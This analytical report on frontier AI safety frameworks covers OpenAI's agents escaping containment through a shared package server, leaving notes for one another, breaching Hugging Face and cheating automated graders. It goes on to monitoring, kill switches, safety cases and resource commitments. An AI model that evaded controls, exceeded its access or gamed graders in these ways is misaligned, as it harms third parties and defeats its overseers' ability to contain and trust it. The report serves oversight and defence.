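OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its products because they would have hidden the models' full hacking ability, so containment was the only remaining safeguard. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and had a path to the outside. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server to get online. They found login credentials that strangers had left exposed, used them to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the test,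 and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents had been misusing the same server for two months. In May, agents in training had started leaving notes there for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Heavy activity by the agents took the server down on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders closed the known holes and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents found another way out the next day.

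Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI was also slow to recognise the attack as its own. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July.

All three kinds of safeguard had failed or were missing. Containment depended on one shared server, so a single flaw there disabled several restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the prototype because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Training had also taught the model some of the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that agents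 had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they had no reason to access, and that both behaviours had increased during training.

The test made this worse because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that could keep working longer were more likely to join in. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI can't simply train agents to be less persistent.

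### A framework with its main checkpoint at release

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The company never planned to deploy the prototype, and it didn't declare any model Critical until September. So as far as the company knew in July, its framework did not require special safeguards for the model that did most of the damage.

Other companies' frameworks can have the same problem, because developers have to test for dangerous abilities with the filters off. If containment depends on the test result, the model is least protected during the test, when nobody yet knows what it can do. A framework can avoid this by matching containment to the worst result the test could plausibly produce. For a hacking test, that means containment strong enough to hold a model that turns out to be an excellent hacker.

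OpenAI's legal framework defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, which is what happened. But to protect people from a risk, a document must also specify which safeguard applies and when. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control were mostly exploratory, and its main requirement for safeguards applied before a release.

OpenAI argues that the test did not resemble its products. It found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT can reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are good news for customers, though some are preliminary and OpenAI designed the measurements after the incident. They also support protecting research models better, because they suggest that OpenAI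 already had tools that would have helped but wasn't using them where it ran its least predictable models.

OpenAI similarly claims that its present monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour with the benefit of hindsight. Staff had also received alerts in June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert might not have led them to stop it.

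### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company has four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The balance between these layers changes as the model gains access to more of the world.

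Isolation is the main protection during research. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models in training have no live internet access and are surrounded by several separate barriers. OpenAI had concluded in August that its controls must be independent of one another, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. The lesson of the invented example also applies to networks, where two barriers that rely on one server fail together.

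Isolation becomes impractical once staff start using a model for their work, because they may give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. ITHome reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment and live monitoring, and watches especially for models that evade restrictions or send out sensitive data.

Internal use can also reveal problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. A limited group inside the company used it and encountered new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is a good argument for not relying on tests alone, and for treating internal use as a separate stage, with fewer people and closer supervision than a public release.

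When OpenAI releases a model, it has to protect against misuse as well as misalignment. The main difficulty becomes the number of users, because with so many of them even rare failures will happen often. The deployment measures that dominated earlier frameworks matter most at this stage.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules address the June mistake. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which takes considerable computing power. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. In June, the staff on call instead needed a reason to stop the test and didn't see one.

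OpenAI has also built a central off switch, the Control Room. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report by the Russian-language news site The Insider, explains how it works. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from the Control Room before it produces output. When a person or the monitoring model stops a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. If the Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the models stop too, so a model could not keep itself running by crashing the switch.

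On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Containment had failed again, two months after the Hugging Face incident, but this time monitoring caught it, according to The Insider, and the company halted work on its most capable models. One success doesn't establish how often monitoring works. It does show that monitoring worked at least once when containment failed, and defence in depth requires layers that fail separately.

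On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

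Developers can easily measure perplexity during training, before a model has done anything dangerous. But perplexity is only loosely related to the danger. Two models could predict text equally well while one hides its reasoning better, perhaps because of how its developer trained it afterwards. Even with a limit based on perplexity, developers would therefore still need to test the monitoring directly.

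### Safety cases

Someone has to put all this evidence together and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a safety case does this in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment. Unlike a set of test results, a safety case has to explain why the results support the conclusion.

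Safety cases for AI typically use three types of argument:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause the harm, even if it or its user tries.
- **Control:** the model might be able to cause the harm, but the safeguards would prevent it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt the harm, even where it could succeed.

Inability arguments are the easiest to support with tests, but they stop working as models improve. Developers then need control arguments, which depend on safeguards that a model could learn to defeat. Alignment arguments could eventually matter most, but they have the weakest evidence. Most real cases will mix the three. For instance, the claim that monitors would catch a misbehaving model is a control argument, but it assumes the model is unable to hide its reasoning.

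OpenAI has begun to require safety cases well before release. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, grouped under alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should, among other things, stop rewarding cheating, have people and AI agents check the training tasks, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and keep records that agents can't alter. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, since a model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

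The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it can't yet make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. But by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider. ITHome reports that the company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slows releases.

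To see whether a safety case would have prevented the July break-in, suppose OpenAI had written one on 7 July, before it restarted the hacking tests. An inability argument would have depended on the model being unable to find unknown flaws in the package server, but OpenAI was running the test partly to learn whether it could find flaws like these. A control argument would have depended on the agents having no way onto the internet, but agents had found one in May. An alignment argument would have depended on the agents not trying to get online, but the training records contained plenty of evidence that they would.

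An honest and well-informed case would have failed, and OpenAI would have had good reason to keep the tests closed. But whoever wrote it might not have been well informed. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the message board was, and OpenAI measured the growth of cheating in training only afterwards. Someone writing a case from what those leaders knew could have reported that staff had found and closed the holes, and the case would have looked convincing for about a day.

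### Whether a company can argue itself into a conclusion

Critics of safety cases can point to this example. The company chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and judges the result, usually when it already wants to go ahead. A skilled writer can build a plausible argument for almost any decision, and the orderly structure of a safety case may make weak evidence look stronger. A fixed rule, such as a ban on training above a certain test score, is cruder but much harder to argue around.

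A safety case gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. A critic has little to check if a company says only that it has judged a model safe, but could refute a claim that no agent can reach the internet with one counterexample. This works only if someone outside the company has the access and independence to look for one.

In November, OpenAI signed safety agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it.

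Apollo's part comes closest to reviewing a safety case. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evidence from July shows how much work some of these claims will take.

| Claim that Apollo will assess | What the July incident suggests |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers | For the prototype, training had rewarded cheating and unauthorised probing, which are closely related |
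| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | The hacking test brought out attempts to get around controls and to deceive the automated graders |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | OpenAI could miss attempts wherever its monitoring isn't running |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | The agents wrote openly about deceiving the graders, which is encouraging for models of that generation |

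A clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if monitors can't detect the reasoning. An outside team can test the monitors by setting up models to misbehave and checking whether the monitors catch them.

The terms of the review limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

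The scope of a review matters as much as access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation, to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July of the Hugging Face incident. They produced 91 pages on that week. The notes in May, the alert in June and the decision to let the test continue all fell outside that period, so the public account of those events comes mainly from OpenAI. Reviewers of a safety case need the right to ask for earlier records, because evidence against a claim may predate the written claim.

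## Why a commitment to resource risk work matters

Every test and safeguard in a framework takes resources. In the paracetamol case, even a simple filter needs a pharmacist to keep the table of doses up to date, computing power to check each answer, and a few weeks of testing before launch. A company could describe this filter in full in its framework and then leave it to one engineer with five other projects. A company can guard against this by committing publicly to the resources it will give to risk work.

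### Five resources

| Resource | What risk work needs it for | What a shortage looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Writing scenarios, building tests, answering alerts | An alert on Friday night waits until Monday |
| Money | Outside experts, laboratory trials, rewards for people who report flaws | A written test takes the place of a trial with novices |
| Computing power | Long tests that testers repeat many times, monitoring, research on alignment | Testers run a task 50 times when they need 300 runs |
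| Calendar time | Testing between the end of training and the release | The company announces a launch date before testers have finished |
| Access to models | Work with unreleased models and with versions that don't refuse | Testers study the public version and miss what the new one can do |

The resources needed for risk work are only partly interchangeable. A rich company can hire more testers, but it can't buy time that it didn't set aside for testing, and it may have to order computing power years in advance. Access to models costs very little, but managers have to permit it.

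Computing power affects what testers can find out as well as how fast they work, because a model that runs out of time may fail a task it could otherwise do. Under the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies should account for the foreseeable computing resources available when a model runs.

### What the clauses call for

Clause VI of the Seoul commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, commits companies to supporting their other promises by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". The EU Code calls for "appropriate" resources, including people, money, computing power and access to information.

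NIST's *Govern*, part of the playbook that accompanies the institute's framework, notes that risk-management resources are "finite in any organization" and recommends directing them to the most important issues. It advises managers to delegate "the power, resources, and authorization" for risk work to each appropriate level. Teams need power as well as resources, because a team with a generous budget but no authority can still lose its testing time to a launch. *Govern* also recommends policies to counteract market incentives that may hinder risk work.

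None of these clauses gives an amount. That is understandable in texts for organisations of very different sizes, since an amount that suits a start-up would be far too small for Google. But a company writing its own framework knows its size and could be more specific.

The published frameworks rarely specify how many staff or how much computing power a company will devote to risk work. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest, with an estimate that the company's stricter security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security and related tasks. Anthropic did not commit to that figure, which covered only security, and has since replaced that version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which now contains the company's plans, sets dates for results but does not specify a number of staff or share of computing power.

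### The argument for a public promise

Risk work needs skilled people and computing power, which are scarce and which product teams also want. When competitors are close behind, managers tend to favour the product, because a late launch costs money immediately while a skipped test usually has no consequences that anyone notices. If the company has publicly promised a definite amount of staff and computing power for risk work, outsiders can see when managers take it back. Managers then have to explain themselves, which makes the promise harder to break.

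Each step of this argument is open to question, beginning with scarcity. Money is not very scarce at the largest developers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. People are scarcer. When Anthropic needed more staff for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, it took them mainly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A promise of money alone would therefore protect risk work less than a promise of engineers or chips.

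Different kinds of risk work also compete for resources, so a company can keep its total resources for safety constant and still leave one part with too little. In an experimental project on extreme security, Anthropic built prototypes of isolated working environments but did not focus on corresponding physical security, "in favor of other work".

Product work competes for these resources with some kinds of risk work much more than with others. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters that protect both its model weights and its trade secrets, so it would have good commercial reasons to build them even if it didn't care about catastrophe. A company has much less commercial reason to run a laboratory trial whose best outcome is finding that its model doesn't help novices, so a commitment is most useful for work of that kind.

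It is harder to establish whether products usually win, because companies seldom publish their internal arguments about chips. Anthropic's commercial incentives have certainly grown. It is now a public company worth about a trillion dollars, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that Anthropic also argues in the prospectus that the computing power it devotes to using Claude internally speeds up development and strengthens its lead. An executive who believes this must accept losing some of that lead for every chip assigned to testing.

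But a prospectus is written to attract investors, and Anthropic's later conduct suggests that product work doesn't always take priority. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that the company would not slow down on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Still, the decision followed a summer in which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real systems, and a company that adds resources voluntarily can remove them just as easily when attention fades.

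Finally, a commitment is harder to abandon once it is public. Anthropic says it publishes its goals partly as a "forcing function", because many of them require departments with different managers to work together. It believes its Responsible Scaling Policy served this purpose when the company was building stricter protections against weapons misuse. This is the company's account of its own success, but the mechanism is plausible, since an engineer who needs help from another department can point to a public deadline. Anthropic also shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so hundreds of people inside the company can notice if it abandons a goal.

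But companies can still withdraw a commitment and accept the consequences. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 even though, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. A promise makes withdrawal somewhat harder, and harder still when outsiders can say exactly what the company has failed to deliver.

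### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, which was an unusually definite commitment compared with "sufficient resources".

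In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. According to these people, OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

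One of Fortune's sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

Leike complained of the shortage under his own name, and his account agrees with those of the anonymous sources, though people who leave a company after a dispute may describe it unkindly. OpenAI's best defence would be that the four years had barely started and that it was free to leave most of the computing power until the end. Nobody could then show before July 2027 that it had broken its promise. But this reading makes the promise almost worthless to the people it was meant to help, because a research team can't do the first three years of its work with chips that arrive in the fourth.

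OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the Paris summit of February 2025, describes a preparedness team, safety and alignment research teams, platform safety teams and a board committee that can delay releases. It gives no headcount or share of computing power for any of them, and doesn't mention the 2023 pledge. OpenAI had no obligation to include the pledge, because it wasn't one of the summit commitments. But the company had promised "sufficient resources" at Seoul, and readers can't tell from the update how much it was providing.

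The other difficulty is what the 20 percent is a share of. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had already secured, not of what it would have later. Suppose it had 100 units in July 2023 and ten times as much four years later. The table shows how much the team would get in the fourth year under each reading.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the fourth year | Share of the 1,000 units OpenAI then has |
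|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 stock in every year | 20 | 2 percent |
| 20 percent in total, spread evenly | 5 | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent in total, mostly at the end (1, 1, 2 and then 16) | 16 | 1.6 percent |
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 200 | 20 percent |

OpenAI's wording rules out the last reading, but people who remember the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's computing power" are thinking of something similar. Even "secured" is ambiguous, because a company may have secured chips that its supplier hasn't delivered yet.

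A fixed base is defensible because OpenAI couldn't know in 2023 how much compute it would own in 2027, and 20 percent of what it had was a lot for one research team. A team can also plan its experiments better when it knows how much compute it will have. But if larger models need larger safety experiments, a fixed amount will cover less and less of what the team needs. A company that prefers a fixed base should state the amount in units that don't change, such as chip-hours a year, and say when it will review the figure.

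### What monitoring costs

Another 20 percent figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its most capable models after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent more computing power relative to the workloads it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). eWeek also describes the extra computing power as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster", and Constantin calls it "a fifth of the machine".

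Both descriptions use the wrong base. If the monitored jobs use 30 units out of a cluster's 100, monitoring adds 6 units:

30 × 0.20 = 6

That is 6 percent of the cluster. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would use less than a fifth of the cluster, because the cluster would have to hold both the work and the monitoring. Of every 100 units, about 83 would go to the work and 17, or a sixth, to monitoring it.

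OpenAI's actual spending depends on how many jobs the rule covers. Constantin reports that monitoring is now mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever Astra runs with tools outside training. These may be some of the company's largest jobs, so the share could be well above 6 percent. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

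In one respect this rule protects risk work better than the 2023 pledge did, because the resources it provides grow with the activity that creates the risk. If the monitored jobs grow from 30 units to 300, monitoring grows from 6 to 60 without anyone asking for more. A manager who wants those chips back has to switch off monitoring on a particular job, which is easier to notice than a refused request.

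However, the rule provides resources for only one safeguard and none for research into better ones. The 20 percent overhead would also be a poor commitment by itself. If engineers find a way to monitor equally well with half the resources, the overhead drops to 10 percent without making anyone less safe. It makes more sense to commit to coverage, meaning which jobs the company will monitor and how quickly it will respond to an alert, and to publish the overhead as information.

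### Figures on safety staff and spending in 2026

Anthropic has published one of the few figures for a whole company's safety work. It estimated that this work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent in the same week.

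The base is again easy to misread, because it leaves out the computing power that serves customers. If research took half of Anthropic's total, safety would take 3 percent of it. It is also unclear how far the two categories overlap, since a safety experiment that Claude runs by itself might count in both. One week is a small sample, and that week fell just before Anthropic began to review its faulty evaluations and moved engineers to safety work, so safety's share may well have risen since.

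Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that it had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The filing also shows that its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres could be worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though some are conditional.

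Anthropic also commits $200 million to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). One of its computing contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so $200 million would pay for roughly two days of it. The $200 million funds a different kind of research from safety work, so it is not a fair measure of Anthropic's safety budget. None of these figures separates safety spending from other spending, so investors cannot use them to tell whether safety spending is keeping pace with revenue.

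The staffing figures are also hard to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and security work, and in November it added more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur, writing about the November announcement, describes those who had already moved only as "dozens" of technical employees, so it is hard to tell how the two counts fit together. The counts also don't show what share of the technical staff now does risk work or how long these people will stay.

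Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work a company does. In April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock pay. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. List prices overstate what the use costs Anthropic, but the trend is clear. Claude now runs experiments and automates evaluations and safety audits, so a safety team's output depends heavily on how much it can use the models. A company could truthfully report that a fifth of its staff work on safety while giving them only 2 percent of its computing power.

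### Promising results instead

One objection to all such figures is that they measure inputs, not results. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety research that finds nothing useful, while a competitor fixes a dangerous flaw in an afternoon. The public cares more about whether the flaw is fixed than about how much was spent. On this view, a company should promise specific results and decide for itself what resources to use.

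Anthropic's roadmap is the best test of the idea because it consists of dated goals. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have a system that investigates possible cyberattacks on some of its products with little or no human help, and to log and analyse all critical development work. It aims to make broad improvements to its security by 1 July 2027.

Anthropic met one goal early. It pays outsiders who find ways around its filters against biological weapons, and in February 2026 it set a goal of finding such jailbreaks at least as well as all these people together by 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with human entries on eight questions, against three generations of filters. The system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and better in 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the human contests had taken weeks to months. Anthropic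 says it met the goal on 6 October 2026.

This is a good result, and the public learned more from it than it would have from a promise of staff or chips. Its first weakness is that Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. The second is that the goal concerned what hundreds of people could find collectively, but the system was compared only with the best single entry for each question, which leaves out the variety of their methods. That variety matters because a filter that stops the best method can still fail against the tenth-best.

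Another of Anthropic's goals, due by 1 October 2026, was to check its training data systematically against Claude's Constitution, which describes how the model should behave, and to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had done much of the work, including regular alignment assessments, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped running the training data check routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

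Anthropic designed this check to find problems that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result provides little information about problems Claude can't see. Stopping a check that finds nothing may still be a sensible use of resources. But a promise of resources would have left the team with the time and chips to try a better method, while under a promise of results the company could retire the goal and move the team to other work.

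How easy the goals are matters too. In the spring Anthropic completed one goal by writing an internal report on data retention and another by choosing and starting two security projects. It had said beforehand that it was highly confident of completing both. GovAI notes that Anthropic describes its goals as "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. A company that worries about its reputation can avoid falling short by choosing goals it has nearly reached.

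Committing resources proves little by itself, but promising results can't replace it. A company can usefully promise results when it can describe success in advance, as with a tool that finds jailbreaks. In open research, such as learning to tell whether a model hides its aims, nobody knows what the result will be or when it will come. A commitment of resources protects this work, which is otherwise the easiest for managers to cut because they miss no deadline by doing so.

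### Relabelled work and wasted money

A company can also meet a target by changing what it counts. Suppose it has 1,000 technical employees, 60 of whom do safety work, and it promises to raise their share to 15 percent. If it then counts the 90 engineers who protect customers' accounts from hackers as safety staff, the share rises from 6 to 15 percent without any change in the work people do.

Much work is hard to classify as safety or commercial work, even for an honest company. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. An evaluator who finds that a model cheats on programming tasks helps the product team as much as the safety team. Anthropic's restricted clusters are also hard to classify, because they protect trade secrets as well as the public.

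To discourage relabeling, a company should publish its definition of risk work along with the number and say how it treats borderline cases. It might count only work whose main purpose is to reduce a risk in the framework, and report security separately. If it later changes the definition, it should recalculate earlier years too, as companies do when they change their accounting methods. An outside reviewer could then pick 50 projects at random and check how the company had classified them. Some disputes would remain, but outsiders would have a published number and definition to challenge.

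A more practical objection is that fixed shares waste money. The right amount depends on the danger and on the quality of the available projects, and both change, so a fixed share such as 20 percent won't stay right. If a company has to spend more than its good projects can absorb, managers will fund bad ones. Automation makes this worse because it can suddenly lower the cost of a task. Anthropic's jailbreak finder now does in two days what used to take weeks, so a budget based on the old method would be larger than the work requires.

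This is a good argument against a high fixed share but a weak one against a minimum. A company can set the minimum below what it expects to need, let safety teams carry unused computing power into the next quarter, and allocate less than the minimum if it publishes the reason. It can also publish how often managers refuse safety teams' requests for staff or chips. If the teams are turning down resources, the minimum is too high. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had too few resources, and a count of refused requests would have revealed this long before the resignations.

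The best-known proposal for spending a fixed share of AI budgets on safety and ethical use sets a much larger share than any developer is known to have adopted. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, May 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to commit at least a third of their AI research and development budgets. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

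Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of the one-third share Bengio and Hinton propose, but the comparison is rough because their figure refers to budgets rather than computing power and covers a broader category. It is also a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of what particular projects would cost. A company that jumped from 6 to 33 percent within a year would probably waste a good deal, because it would have to hire faster than it could find capable people. It could instead raise the share by a few points a year and stop if its safety teams ran out of worthwhile work. The proposal is more useful as a challenge to companies that call safety a priority but publish no share.

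### What a checkable commitment states

Outsiders can check a commitment only if it states an amount, a base, a period, a definition of the work, an owner and a verifier. The table compares OpenAI's 2023 pledge with an invented commitment, in which the 15 percent is only an example.

| Element | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A checkable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 percent | At least 15 percent |
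| Base | Computing power secured by July 2023 | All computing power used for research in the same quarter |
| Period | Four years, with no published schedule | Every quarter from January 2027 to December 2030 |
| Definition | Work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people | Tests, monitoring and research mainly meant to reduce a risk in the framework, with a public list of borderline cases |
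| Owner | A research team that OpenAI later dissolved | A named executive who can reserve chips without the product teams' consent |
| Verifier | None named | An outside auditor who sees the records of research jobs and publishes the share |

The owner of the commitment needs enough authority to secure chips for risk work when a product team wants the same ones. The NIST playbook mentions that some organisations give a designated officer both authority and resources, "human and budgetary". It also recommends separate management for testing and development. If the owner reported to the head of product, the company could formally keep the commitment while giving its safety teams the lowest priority for chips.

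Computing power should be easier to verify than most other things in a framework. Computers record which jobs ran and for how long, and OpenAI's Control Room already gives every research job an identifier. An auditor would mainly have to check whether the company had labelled the jobs correctly. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could do this if their terms allowed it. Anthropic could publish the result in its yearly review of its own progress, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which already closes with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

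Companies that object to showing competitors how much research they do can publish a percentage, which reveals much less than a total. Anthropic published its 6 percent without giving the total. The commitment also needs separate lines for staff and time, such as a minimum number of full-time testers for each risk domain and a minimum number of working days between the final version of a model and the decision to release it.

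## Who decides, and whether the company is bound by its text

A company can describe good tests and safeguards in its framework and still let one executive release a model against everyone's advice. Much therefore depends on *decision rights*, the rules on who recommends a decision, who approves it, who can veto it and who audits it. An audit is a check by people who don't answer to the decision-makers. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board.

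### From recommendation to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead, and the chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Leadership can act without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the decision. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of breaches. This gives one person a lot of power, and the officer may have to rule on a complaint about a release he or she approved.

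| Decision right | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report, with comments from colleagues |
| Approves | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can veto or reverse | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case depends largely on competitors' risks |
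| Audits | A board committee can demand reports | An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures |
| Changes the framework | Leadership, after the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

A power to reverse a decision is weaker than a power to approve it. Suppose the chief executive releases a model against the advisory group's recommendation, and the board reverses the decision a week later. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though some users may already have misused it. If it published the weights, it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

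Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only if the comparison with competitors plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report that makes this comparison, so they have a good deal of influence over whether they need anyone else's consent. Anthropic could avoid this by letting the Trust decide when the rule applies. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic as saying that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, which makes them better placed to judge.

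Audit is the least developed of these rights. SaferAI's study gave seven of twelve frameworks no marks for it. OpenAI's framework provides for outside audits of security, but not of whether the company followed the framework.

### "We will" and "we may consider"

Who decides matters more when the rules are vague, because whoever decides also interprets them. In its current policy, Anthropic says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain the risk if it has a clear lead with a model that could largely automate AI research. Where none of its promises about competitors applies, it "may consider pausing". A critic can prove a breach of the first commitment by showing that the conditions applied and Anthropic didn't delay, but no conduct could breach the second, because Anthropic could consider pausing and then carry on.

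The word "will" can introduce either a commitment or a plan. Anthropic's statement "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a commitment, because anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule. Anthropic also says it will "work toward a practice of seeking" outside review of these reports, which is a plan because the company could keep working toward it indefinitely.

OpenAI's framework uses "must" and "require" more often, but many of these requirements depend on judgement. For example, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for High models "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

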